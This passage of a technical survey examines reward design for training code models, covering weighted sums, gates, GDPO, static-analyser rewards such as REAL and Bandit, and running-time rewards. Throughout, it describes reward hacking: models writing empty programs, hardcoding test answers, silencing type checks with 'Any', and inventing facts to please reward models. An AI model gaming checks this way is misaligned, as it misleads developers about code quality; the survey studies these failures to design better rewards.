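$$r_i = t_i + w\,q_i .$$

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) trains on a sum of this kind, with one term for correctness and another for the findings of Bandit, a security analyser for Python. In the example with $w = 2$, the four rewards are 2.0, 1.4, 2.6 and 0.6, and their mean is 1.65. The empty program then has an advantage of +0.35 and the untidy one −0.25, so training moves the model away from a program that works and towards one that does nothing. (Models trained on quality scores alone have indeed learned to write empty code, as Kadam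 reports.)

The empty program has a higher reward than the untidy one when $w > 1 + 0.2w$, or $w > 1.25$. But training makes the empty program more likely once $w$ exceeds about 1.18, because its advantage, $0.425w - 0.5$, is then positive.

A weight below 1 avoids this mistake because quality lies between 0 and 1, so every passing program scores above every failing one. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of seven terms with this property. Passing all the tests adds 0.60, running without an error adds 0.25, and format, syntax and compilation add 0.05 each. Similarity to a reference solution adds up to 0.30, and speed adds up to 0.20 if the program passes. A failing program can therefore earn at most 0.70, while a passing program in the right format earns at least 1.00.

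Weights also have less influence than expected when one goal is much easier than another. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for the right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. The model clearly began to write longer answers on the harder problems only when the weight was cut to 0.25. In a run with a smaller model, accuracy dropped while the length score rose to nearly perfect over about the first 100 steps.

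### Gates, priorities and thresholds

A correctness gate gives credit for quality only to programs that pass:

$$r_i = t_i\,(1 + q_i).$$

The rewards become 0, 1.2, 1.8 and 0. The empty program earns nothing for being tidy, so it gets the same reward as the broken one. Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of filter for code generation, translation and repair, where tests are available. One of their examples is Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code runs correctly.

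Liu and colleagues tried a gate on their mathematics task that rewarded short answers only when they were right. The untrained 7B model scored 55.4% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Training with GRPO and the ungated length reward lowered accuracy to 50.2%, and adding the gate raised it to 53.3%. With their own method, described below, accuracy was 53.1% without the gate and 57.7% with it. The gate also made answers longer. It raised the share above the length limit from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with their method, though both shares stayed well below the untrained model's 85.6%.

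A gate blocks only the incorrect programs that fail its tests. The hack from earlier, three `if` statements that return the expected answers, passes the tests and is short and neat. If its quality score were 0.9, its gated reward would be 1.9, higher than the good program's 1.8.

Strict priority ordering, also called lexicographic ordering, compares programs by their test results first and uses quality only to break ties. It ranks the four programs in the order good, untidy, empty, broken. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) orders answers this way for training. It puts correct answers first, sorts them into bands by length, and uses a reward model's preference to order the answers within each band. Incorrect answers get an infinite sorting value, so even the shortest ranks below every correct one.

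A formula meant to give some requirements priority can easily do the opposite. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose scientific ideas, uses five primary criteria and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of criteria it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore earns 7, more than the 5 earned by an idea that meets every primary criterion.

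Training can also prioritize some goals over others without combining them in one reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, 2026) trains a separate specialist model for each goal, then has a student model learn from them. For each answer, the method finds the most important goal on which the student falls short and uses that goal's specialist as the teacher. It also removes any part of the teacher's correction that conflicts with the specialists for more important goals. In tests on mathematics, this protected the top-priority abilities better than the alternatives Jang tested.

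A threshold turns quality into a constraint:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{if } q_i \ge c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $c = 0.5$, only the good program gets a nonzero reward, and the untidy program gets the same advantage as the empty one. Thresholds suit requirements with a natural limit, such as answering a request within 200 milliseconds. Readability has no such limit, so 0.5 would be an arbitrary choice. If no sampled program meets the threshold, the whole group gets equal rewards and the model learns nothing from it. The correctness gate applies a threshold to the test score instead, and quality counts only if the score reaches it.

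### When all the programs pass, or none do

Now let all four programs pass, the case in which tests alone produce no update. A weighted sum or a gate restores a signal, because the constant test score drops out when we subtract the mean and only differences in quality remain. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight as well:

$$A_i = \frac{w\,(q_i - \bar q)}{w\,\sigma_q} = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q}.$$

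In such a group, a quality weight of 0.01 has practically the same effect as a weight of 10. Normalisation also removes the size of the differences, as it did with the two running times earlier. Quality scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 give advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same as scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the unavoidable noise in the normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. Sorting quality into a few broad bands helps, because tiny differences then usually count as ties.

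The same calculation gives a worse result when all four programs fail. If the original quality scores are kept and every test score is 0, normalising the weighted sum gives the empty program an advantage of +1.27, the highest in the group, whatever the weight. Even with a weight of 0.01, training would teach the model to write nothing on tasks it can't solve. Strict priority scored by rank has the same effect, because the empty program comes first among the failures. Under the gate, all four rewards are zero and there is no update, which is a good reason to prefer the gate to a small weight.

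This may explain a collapse reported in *OrderGrad* (2026). Its baseline was GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a length penalty of at most 0.2. Correct answers always scored higher than incorrect ones, but the model's performance still deteriorated and its outputs collapsed. *OrderGrad* attributes this to interference from the length penalty but doesn't trace it to groups in which every answer was wrong.

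### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues object that when GRPO normalises the sum of several rewards, it can lose the difference between a program that is better in one respect and a program that is better in two. For example, if two programs are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give normalised advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. These figures use the sample standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues do, which divides by one less than the group size.

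Their alternative is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \bar r_1}{\sigma_1} + \dots + w_n\,\frac{r_{n,i} - \bar r_n}{\sigma_n}.$$

In the two-program example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, so the program that is better in both respects is reinforced more strongly. A further normalisation over the whole training batch then keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

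Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases, but it failed in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They trained a 1.5B model to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, none of the model's answers had the right format in the final test, compared with 76.33% for ordinary GRPO and 80.66% for GDPO.

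For the four programs, GDPO with equal weights ranks the empty program (+0.27) above the untidy one (−0.12), whereas a plain sum with equal weights would have ranked them correctly. GDPO divides each set of scores by its standard deviation, which is 0.50 for the tests and 0.33 for quality. This raises the effective weight of quality to 0.50/0.33, or about 1.49, which is above the tipping point of 1.25. The less the quality scores vary, the larger their effective weight becomes, so if they differed only by measurement noise, GDPO would still give that noise the same weight as passing the tests. GDPO therefore needs a gate as much as GRPO does, and Liu and colleagues use one for length in their coding experiment.

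That experiment used a 7B model trained on 24,000 programming problems and evaluated on four benchmarks. With rewards for the share of tests passed and for length, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points above GRPO's. With a third reward for running without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its share of programs that crashed or failed to compile was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower. None of these rewards measures readability or ease of change, and the length limit applies to the model's whole response, including its reasoning.

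The advantage doesn't carry over reliably to other settings. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on four sizes of the same code model. Average pass@1 differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller models and was 1.6 points higher with GDPO for the 7B model. The share of passing programs that ran faster than the reference was higher with GDPO for two sizes and lower for the other two. Some of these speed figures are based on very few programs, since the smaller models solved fewer than one in ten of the 228 test problems.

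Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, keeps the plain sum but changes the divisor that GRPO applies to it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a reward with a wide numerical range can dominate the divisor and thereby the size of the update. In one of their examples with three rewards, a single reward accounts for 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO instead calculates the divisor from the correlations between the rewards, which don't depend on their ranges. Average pass@1 was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO. However, all programs in a group share the same divisor, so the method changes how strongly the model learns from the group but not how the programs are ranked, and the empty program would keep the rank set by the reward weights.

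### What happens to qualities that the reward leaves out

Any combined reward will leave out some qualities because nobody can measure them well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines this problem in economics, where an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity or clear writing, which the tests don't cover.

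The best rate of pay for the measured task depends on how the tasks interact. If the measurement has no noise, the rate is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}} .$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. $C_{12}$ is how strongly effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of additional effort on the unmeasured task rises. With $B_1 = B_2 = 1$, if the tasks compete for the worker's time and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, the employer should pay a rate of only 0.5. If effort on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the rate should be 1.5.

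In an extreme case, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show this for a building contractor whose speed can be measured but whose attention to detail can't, assuming the job is worthless without that attention. They also assume that people do some work without a bonus. Code models meet a similar condition, because they learn many good habits from human code before reinforcement learning starts.

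*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI training. In its model, a fixed budget of effort is divided among qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The division depends partly on the reward and partly on what the user would want. The paper proves that qualities outside the reward get less effort than they would under the best possible division. It adds that an unmeasured quality can "free-ride" on a measured one if the same effort improves both.

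In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under several assumptions, optimising an incomplete proxy for long enough can make the user worse off than before by an arbitrarily large amount.

- The user values every attribute, but resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another.
- Such trades eventually become bad for the user, for instance because each further improvement is worth less.
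- The optimiser pushes the proxy all the way to its maximum.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm.

In a small case adapted from their example, a program has scores for correctness, speed, readability and ease of change. The user's benefit is the sum of the four scores. No score can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100. At the start, correctness and speed are 1 and the other two are 7, so the benefit is 16. The reward is the sum of correctness and speed only. As these two rise together and the others fall, the benefit grows until all four are 5, which gives the highest possible benefit, 20. The reward is then only 10, and it can still rise to 14.1 if correctness and speed go to 7.07 and the others to zero. That would reduce the user's benefit to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

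In this example, the floor of zero limits the loss. Stopping at the right moment would have prevented it. So would holding readability and ease of change constant, one of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. The term in GRPO that keeps a model close to an earlier version is a rough form of this remedy, but it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

#### CoRe-Code as a test case

If correctness competed strongly with other qualities, training for correctness should make code worse in other respects. *CoRe-Code* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In its system, a planner model describes an algorithm and a coder model turns the description into a program. Both learn mainly from test results. The planner is also rewarded for plans that lead to code with low time complexity, meaning that running time grows slowly with input size. The coder is also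 rewarded for low memory use, but only if its program passes every test.

Dou and colleagues compared two trained 7B models with their untrained versions on four benchmarks, giving eight comparisons per measure. Running time and memory use each improved in seven of the eight. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts branches and loops, also fell in seven, even though it was not part of the reward. For the general-purpose model it fell from 4.4 to 3.9 on LiveBench, and the only increase was from 6.9 to 7.2 on CodeForces.

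Only the complexity results test the theory, because the training rewarded improvements in time and memory directly. They show no sign of harm. Complexity may have benefited from the reward for speed, since an algorithm with fewer nested loops tends to be faster and also has a lower complexity count. The study can't show that rewarding correctness alone would have had this effect, because it doesn't compare the model on these measures with one trained only on tests, and the planning step may itself have made the code simpler. Cyclomatic complexity is also a weak measure of maintainability, as the tangled address function showed.

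#### Neglect and active harm

The theories are compatible with this result if we distinguish neglect of a quality from active harm to it. A quality is neglected if it ends up lower than it would have been had the reward included it, and actively harmed if it ends up lower than before training. Wang and Huang prove that neglect occurs, which is possible even while the quality improves. Suppose a model divides 100 units of effort equally between correctness and readability. Test-only training then makes it four times as capable, giving it 400 units, but shifts the division to 80:20. Readability now gets 80 units, which is more than the original 50 but less than the 200 it would have received from an equal division. If the model had not become more capable, readability would have dropped to 20 units, which is active harm.

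To distinguish the two, a researcher would need three models: the model before training, one trained only on tests, and one trained on both tests and the quality. Dou and colleagues' tables on code quality include only the first kind and a mixture of the other two.

An experiment with chat models suggests that harm is likely when a reward model cannot check facts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against two such reward models. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of the questions designed to test this, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other tended to favour answers that explained how to look something up, and models trained on it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

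The models also tended to agree with users' wrong suggestions. Neither reward model scored such answers much higher or lower than correct ones, and the tendency hardly changed during training. The faults that did increase were those that raised the score.

If code models behave similarly, training on tests that don't measure readability will mostly leave it unchanged, unless a constraint such as a length limit makes it harder for code to be both readable and passing. Adding a poor measure of quality to the reward can be worse than leaving quality out. For example, an analyser that gives an empty file full marks creates an incentive to write empty files, which test-only training does not.

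## Static analysers as a reward for maintainability, style and security

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for code in which an analyser found no defects. The model learned to write empty programs or only comments. Their method, REAL, therefore adds unit tests to the reward. They also trained versions on tests alone and on the analyser alone, which shows the effect of each part of the reward.

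### How REAL scores a program

REAL has one detector for maintainability and another for security, which the researchers built themselves. The security detector covers 18 weaknesses from the CWE catalogue, including command injection, cross-site scripting and missing authorisation. In most cases, it traces how data moves through the program and reports a weakness if outside data can reach a place where it could do harm without passing through a safeguard that the detector recognises. It also reports uncertain cases, because the researchers cared more about catching weaknesses than about avoiding false alarms.

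For example, this code searches a hotel's database for rooms of the type that a user has entered:

```python
query = f"SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room_type}'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

A user who enters `x' OR '1'='1` gets every room, because the database treats part of the input as a command. The detector finds a path from the user's input to `cursor.execute` and reports an SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the value separately from the command:

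```python
query = "SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE type = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (room_type,))
```

REAL uses MyPy, an existing Python type checker, to assess maintainability. MyPy warns, for instance, if a function has no type annotations (labels for the kind of data it accepts and returns) or if the code tries to divide text by a number. Yao and colleagues define maintainability as including consistent style and modular structure, which a type checker does not measure.

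The reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = \alpha\,q + (1-\alpha)\,f .$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 if it finds anything, and $f$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes. Code that doesn't run gets −1. Yao and colleagues describe the reward as an average of the two signals, which means $\alpha = 0.5$. They train with proximal policy optimisation, not GRPO.

Under this reward, a program gets credit for avoiding warnings even if it fails its tests. A program that fails every test but triggers no warnings gets 0.5, the same as one that passes every test but triggers one warning. If the training software counts an empty file as code that runs, the file scores the same as a correct program with one missing annotation.

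Yao and colleagues show how the output for one hotel-search task changed during training. At first the program pasted the user's input into the query and joined two conditions with AND where the task called for OR. Later it used question marks as placeholders for the input but still used AND. The final version used placeholders and OR, and also converted the price the user entered into a number. If the versions with AND failed every test, the rewards for the three versions were 0, 0.5 and 1. The security half of the reward reached its maximum earlier than the test half, probably because the same security fix works for every query, while the right condition depends on the task.

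### Results with tests, the analyser or both

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. SecCodePLT+ has 164 test tasks covering many security weaknesses, SafeSQL has 85 database tasks, and APPS+ has 519 algorithmic problems on which MyPy supplies the quality score. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Benchmark | Reward | Passes all tests | No findings | Both |
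|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | Untrained | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| | Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| | Detector only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| | Tests and detector | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |
| SafeSQL | Untrained | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| | Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| | Detector only | 63.5% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| | Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| APPS+ | Untrained | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
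| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Tests and MyPy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The table compares an untrained model, one trained on tests and one trained on both signals, so it can show whether test-only training makes a quality worse or just fails to improve it. On APPS+, test-only training hardly changed the share of programs without type-annotation findings, although adding MyPy to the reward could have raised it to 92.3%.

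On SafeSQL, test-only training made the generated programs less secure. The share of programs without findings fell from 88.2% to 5.9%, and the share that were both correct and free of findings fell from 58.8% to 3.5%. The first drop could partly reflect the model learning to write real queries, since a program that never queries the database can't have an SQL injection, but that wouldn't explain the second. The two smaller models also ended up with findings in more than nine programs out of ten. Yao and colleagues don't explain why. Pasting values into the query may have worked slightly more often early in training, and the training loop may then have amplified the habit because the reward didn't penalise it.

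Adding the detector reduced correctness only slightly. On APPS+, the model trained on both signals matched the one trained on tests alone. It solved one fewer task on SafeSQL and scored 2.4 points lower on SecCodePLT+. For comparison, telling the untrained model to write maintainable code raised its share of programs without MyPy findings only from 15.8% to 23.1%.

Training on the detector alone harmed the 0.5B model much more than the 7B model. The 0.5B model came closest to the early collapse. On APPS+, 99.8% of its programs had no findings, but the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The 7B model lost only 2.5 points on APPS+ and gained 4.3 on SecCodePLT+. This is probably because a capable model can add correct annotations without disturbing the rest of the program, while a weak one can avoid warnings more easily by writing less code.

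Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, also found no collapse at this size. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using only the score from Pylint, a general analyser for Python. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, pass@1 fell by 3.0 points for one model and rose by 0.6 to 3.7 points for the others. Their software computes the Pylint score only if it can extract and parse code from the answer, which rules out an empty answer. Pylint also reports some bugs, such as undefined variables, so a better score can mean more correct code. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure whether the code became more readable or maintainable.

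REAL's quality results have a more basic weakness: the detectors used for the reward also produced the "no findings" figures. A model that had learned to avoid the detector's patterns would therefore score the same as one that had learned to write safe code. When Yao and colleagues replaced the detector in the reward with tests written to expose security holes, the 7B model's share of SecCodePLT+ programs without findings was 47.0%, compared with 82.9% with the detector. That comparison is biased towards the detector reward because the detector also did the scoring. The model trained with the detector also did better on the functional tests, by 75.6% to 63.4%, and this result is more convincing because those tests are independent of the detector.

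Another result raises doubts about the security detector's accuracy. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on solutions known to be safe, without reinforcement learning. At all three sizes, only about 51% of these models' programs on SecCodePLT+ passed the detector. The models may have learned the safe patterns badly, even though they passed 87% to 89% of the functional tests. Or the detector may report weaknesses in many of the safe solutions themselves.

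Finally, each experiment rewarded either security or type checking but not both, so REAL doesn't show whether a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

### Silencing a warning without improving the code

Consider what MyPy would do with the tangled address function from the beginning. The function starts with `def repeated(l):`, and under the kind of settings REAL uses, MyPy reports that it lacks a type annotation. The function passes all its tests, so $f = 1$ and $q = 0$, and the reward is 0.5. The model can double the reward by changing only the beginning:

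```python
from typing import Any

def repeated(l: Any) -> Any:
    r: Any = []
    # the two loops follow, unchanged
```

`Any` lets a value have any type and turns off most type checking for it. MyPy now reports nothing, so the reward is 1.0. A programmer reading the new version still can't tell whether `l` holds addresses, numbers or customer records. The function is also as slow and as awkward to change as before.

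The annotation `list[str]` would have shown readers that the function takes and returns a list of text values, but it would have earned the same 1.0 as `Any`, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer it. The short, clear program from the beginning also has no annotations and would get only 0.5. Training on these programs would therefore favour the tangled function with `Any` over the clear one without annotations.

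MyPy has an optional setting that rejects `Any`, and a developer who noticed the model using `Any` to avoid writing proper annotations could turn it on. That would force the model to write them, but it wouldn't fix the tangled loops, because MyPy has no rule against those.

### A wider range of measures

If the trouble is that MyPy measures too little, one remedy is to measure more. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined existing analysers with their own checks, following a list of common weaknesses published by an industry consortium:

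| Category | What the library looks for | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | Complex functions, unused code, too many arguments or branches, very long files, poor names, missing documentation | Radon, Xenon, Vulture, Pylint |
| Security | Shell injection, unsafe loading of data, weak cryptography, passwords in the code, vulnerable packages | Bandit, own checks |
| Performance | Joining text piece by piece in a loop, reading files or using the network in a loop, oversized data structures | Own checks |
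| Reliability | Careless error handling, files left open, locking mistakes, endless loops, inconsistent types | Own checks, MyPy |

Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity: 0.5 for information, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If the weights of a program's findings add up to $W$, its quality score is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+W}.$$

A program with no findings scores 1, a program with one low-severity finding scores 0.5, and a program with one critical finding scores 0.09. The first low-severity finding lowers the score by 0.5, but the eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01, so a model gains little reward by removing a few findings from a program that has many.

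The sum also isn't adjusted for code length. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) divides its warning counts by lines of code, because longer programs tend to have more warnings. Without that correction, a model can raise its score by writing less code, and Robeyns and Aitchison's quality-trained models did write shorter code on average. This may have been an improvement if the models left out clutter, but leaving out useful checks could also raise the score.

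The full reward is 0.2 for a properly formatted answer, plus 0.3 times the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 times the quality score. With these weights, a properly formatted but empty code block with no findings would earn 0.7, more than the 0.64 earned by a program that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding.

Even so, the models didn't collapse. Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 synthetic Python problems, with and without the quality score:

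| Model | Quality without → with | Correctness without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The smallest model lost more than a quarter of its correctness, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer. The loss also fits the results for REAL, where the smallest model lost the most functional correctness when the reward was based on quality alone. The 3B models may have avoided this partly because the task gave them an existing program to improve.

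Those starting programs also made the task easier for the library. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the problems, which the researchers designed to bring out quality faults because they had found that ordinary benchmarks didn't separate good code from bad on these measures. In one problem, the supplied code hashes every category name for no reason and opens a log file that it never closes. Real code has such faults too, but probably not in every function, so the gains may be smaller there.

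Unlike Yao and colleagues, Robeyns and Aitchison checked their result with human experts. The experts saw pairs of solutions from the two versions of the Qwen model, in random order and without knowing which version wrote which, and picked the one with higher quality. They chose the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that the library's score agrees with what programmers prefer. It is weaker evidence of maintainability, because the experts only read the code and never had to change it. Subtle bugs are also harder to spot in a side-by-side comparison than type hints or unused imports.

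Two of the paper's sample outputs show the difference. In the first, the model trained without the quality score imports a hashing library and never uses it. The quality-trained model's version uses the library, but only in three lines that compute a hash the program then ignores. The program is still shorter overall because other clutter is gone. In the second, the quality-trained model declares that a function returns a whole number, although it returns the word "Overflow" when the result is too large. This wrong annotation is worse for a reader than none. The static analysis library has rules that should flag the new code in both cases, so the model was probably overgeneralising habits rather than successfully gaming the reward.

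### Assigning the reward to particular tokens

In REAL and in Robeyns and Aitchison's work, the whole program gets one quality score, so a missing annotation in the first line counts against every line. An analyser's report usually gives a line number, and training could use it. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, give every token its own reward:

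$$r_t = w_g\,g_t + w_a\,a_t + w_k\,k_t + \sum_i w_i\,u_{i,t} .$$

Here $g_t$ penalises token $t$ if it breaks Python's grammar. The term $a_t$ comes from Ruff, an analyser that reports style problems, common logical errors and possible security holes. The term $k_t$ keeps the model close to its starting point. The terms $u_{i,t}$ are task-specific rewards, such as test results or the outcome of running a robot's program in a simulator. Each $w$ is a weight.

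When Ruff reports a problem, the software penalises the tokens responsible. A failed test has no such location, so its result applies to all the code tokens. In the address function, a warning about the first line would not penalise the loops. Targeting the penalty this way helps if the fix belongs where the warning is, but some faults have no single location. For example, a function may be too complex because of all its branches together.

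The researchers trained a 1.5B model in two settings. For general Python, the reward gave tests a weight of 0.7 and gave 0.1 each to syntax, Ruff and data-flow similarity to a reference solution. Pass@1 rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more tests per problem. For robot programs, the simulator had a weight of 0.8, and syntax and Ruff had 0.1 each. Before training, 77 of the model's 80 programs failed with a Python error and none completed its task. After training, 11 failed with a Python error and 14 completed their tasks, though a 7B model without this training completed 30.

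None of these figures measures style or security, even though the reward includes both. The paper also reports no ablations, which leave out one component at a time, though the researchers call for them in the conclusion. Test-only training might have produced the same gain on MBPP, so the results don't show that Ruff or the token-level rewards helped. The researchers also want to look into normalisation, because the rewards may favour programs of certain lengths.

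*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding each step of an agent's multi-step edits to a project by how much it reduces the number of warnings. If the count goes from 5 to 3, then up to 6 and down to 2, this part of the reward is +2, −3 and +4. The total is 3, the difference between the first count and the last, so an agent can't collect extra reward by creating warnings and then removing them. It could still delete the code that causes them, and Zhang intends the scheme to supplement a reward for completing the task. The paper proves some properties of the reward but reports no training runs.

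### What analysers can and cannot detect

An analyser works best on faults that have a recognisable form in the code, such as an unused import, a missing annotation or user input inside a database command. Many serious faults have no such form. If a web shop lets customers cancel each other's orders, every line may look normal, because the fault is a missing rule about who may cancel an order. REAL's detector looks for missing authorisation, but it has to guess from the code which actions need permission.

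Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how much two common analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, miss. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with separate security tests, 62% to 87% of the working programs from three models failed at least one security test, but the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these. A reward based on the analysers would have treated the rest as secure. This is a serious problem for *SecureCodeRL* and for Robeyns and Aitchison's library, which both rely on Bandit. REAL's detector follows data more closely and may do better, but Yao and colleagues don't report how much it misses.

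False alarms are common too. On RiskyPy, whose tasks were chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions, a judge model rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs as safe. The judge is only a rough standard, since two human experts agreed with each other on just 66% of a sample of 50 programs. A clearer case is BaxBench, where a web server must accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the warning on to the models, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Tests in the reward would penalise this mistake, because nobody could then reach the server, but not a weakness that both the tests and the analyser miss.

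Lunghi and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring progress on RiskyPy. They gave analyser warnings to three models in four ways, for a total of twelve comparisons with unguided models. The number of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all twelve, but the number that worked and that the judge considered secure rose significantly in only two. These models received warnings while writing and had no extra training, so the experiment doesn't show how much REAL's figures overstate its gains. Training could narrow the gap between the two measures, because the model gets more practice at real fixes, or widen it, because over thousands of attempts the model could learn which flaws the analyser doesn't detect.

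## Running time as a reward

Speed looks like the easiest non-functional requirement to measure during training, because the training software already runs every program to test it and only has to time the run as well. Generated code also has plenty of room to get faster. On SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of performance problems in real projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct patches 81% of the time in late 2025 but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speedup. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, starts from this gap. It reports that adding running time to the reward hardly helps by itself, and most of the paper is about fixing the training process so that it does.

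They measure a generated program's speed by comparing its running time with those of a pool of correct human solutions to the same programming-contest problem. A program counts at p50 if it is correct and ranks in the faster half of that pool. At p30 it must be correct and rank in the fastest 30%, and at p100 it only has to be correct.

With test-only training on the original contest tests, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 43.5% of the test problems, but its p50 score was only 18.0%. Chambon and colleagues then gave correct programs more reward for shorter average running times. The p50 score was 18.0% or 18.9%, depending on how they converted seconds into reward.

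### Why the plain running time teaches so little

The original tests were too short to distinguish fast programs from slow ones, just as a list of four addresses is too short to distinguish the two address functions described at the beginning. The contest tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and much of that can be the time it takes to start a program, which is the same for fast and slow algorithms.

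Noise is a bigger problem when the tests are short. A delay of 50 milliseconds is more than half of an average run on the original tests, but a small part of a two-second run. The delays were also common, because Chambon and colleagues at first timed programs on the same machines that were generating text for the training run. When they ran unchanged code again on those machines, its rank among the human solutions changed by 41.2 percentile points on average, enough to take some programs from the fastest 30% to the slowest 30%.

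Speed rewards are also sparse. A program must be both correct and fast to earn one, so there are more groups in which no program earns anything than with a correctness reward alone. Early in a run with a pass-or-fail speed reward, 40–50% of groups can have the same reward for every program, and the model learns nothing from them. In the remaining groups, one lucky timing measurement can determine which program the update reinforces.

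### Longer tests on quieter machines

The first fix was a new dataset, DMC-Optim, built from 12,275 existing contest problems. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate test inputs. Chambon and colleagues sampled tests from these generators and kept those for which the human solutions gave matching answers. This added 430,215 correctness tests and 352,740 optimisation tests, whose large inputs take longer to process. Removing problems with unreliable solutions or tests left 2,723 problems.

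They then kept only the 1,302 problems on which correct human solutions differed clearly in running time. On the original tests, at most 3.8% of problems would have met this standard, compared with 48.2% on the optimisation tests. When they trained instead on problems that failed the standard, the score at p30 was 43.5% lower in relative terms after half the usual number of training steps.

With the enriched tests, training on test results alone raised correctness to 46.9% and the p50 score to 20.6%, partly because very slow programs now exceeded the time limit. Adding the plain running time to the reward raised the p50 score slightly, to 21.7%, but correctness fell to 43.1%.

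Moving the timing to a separate group of processors, where each program runs in isolation, removed most of the noise. Chambon and colleagues had first tried to correct the noisy times by calculation, using 36,660 pairs of measurements, but the corrected times predicted the isolated ones worse than a simple average would have. The isolated service has a milder problem: its overall speed drifts as load and software change. The drift affects all programs similarly, so it can be measured by rerunning the human solutions and then corrected. After this correction, the rank correlation between stored and fresh measurements rose from 0.54 to 0.96.

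### From seconds to a reward

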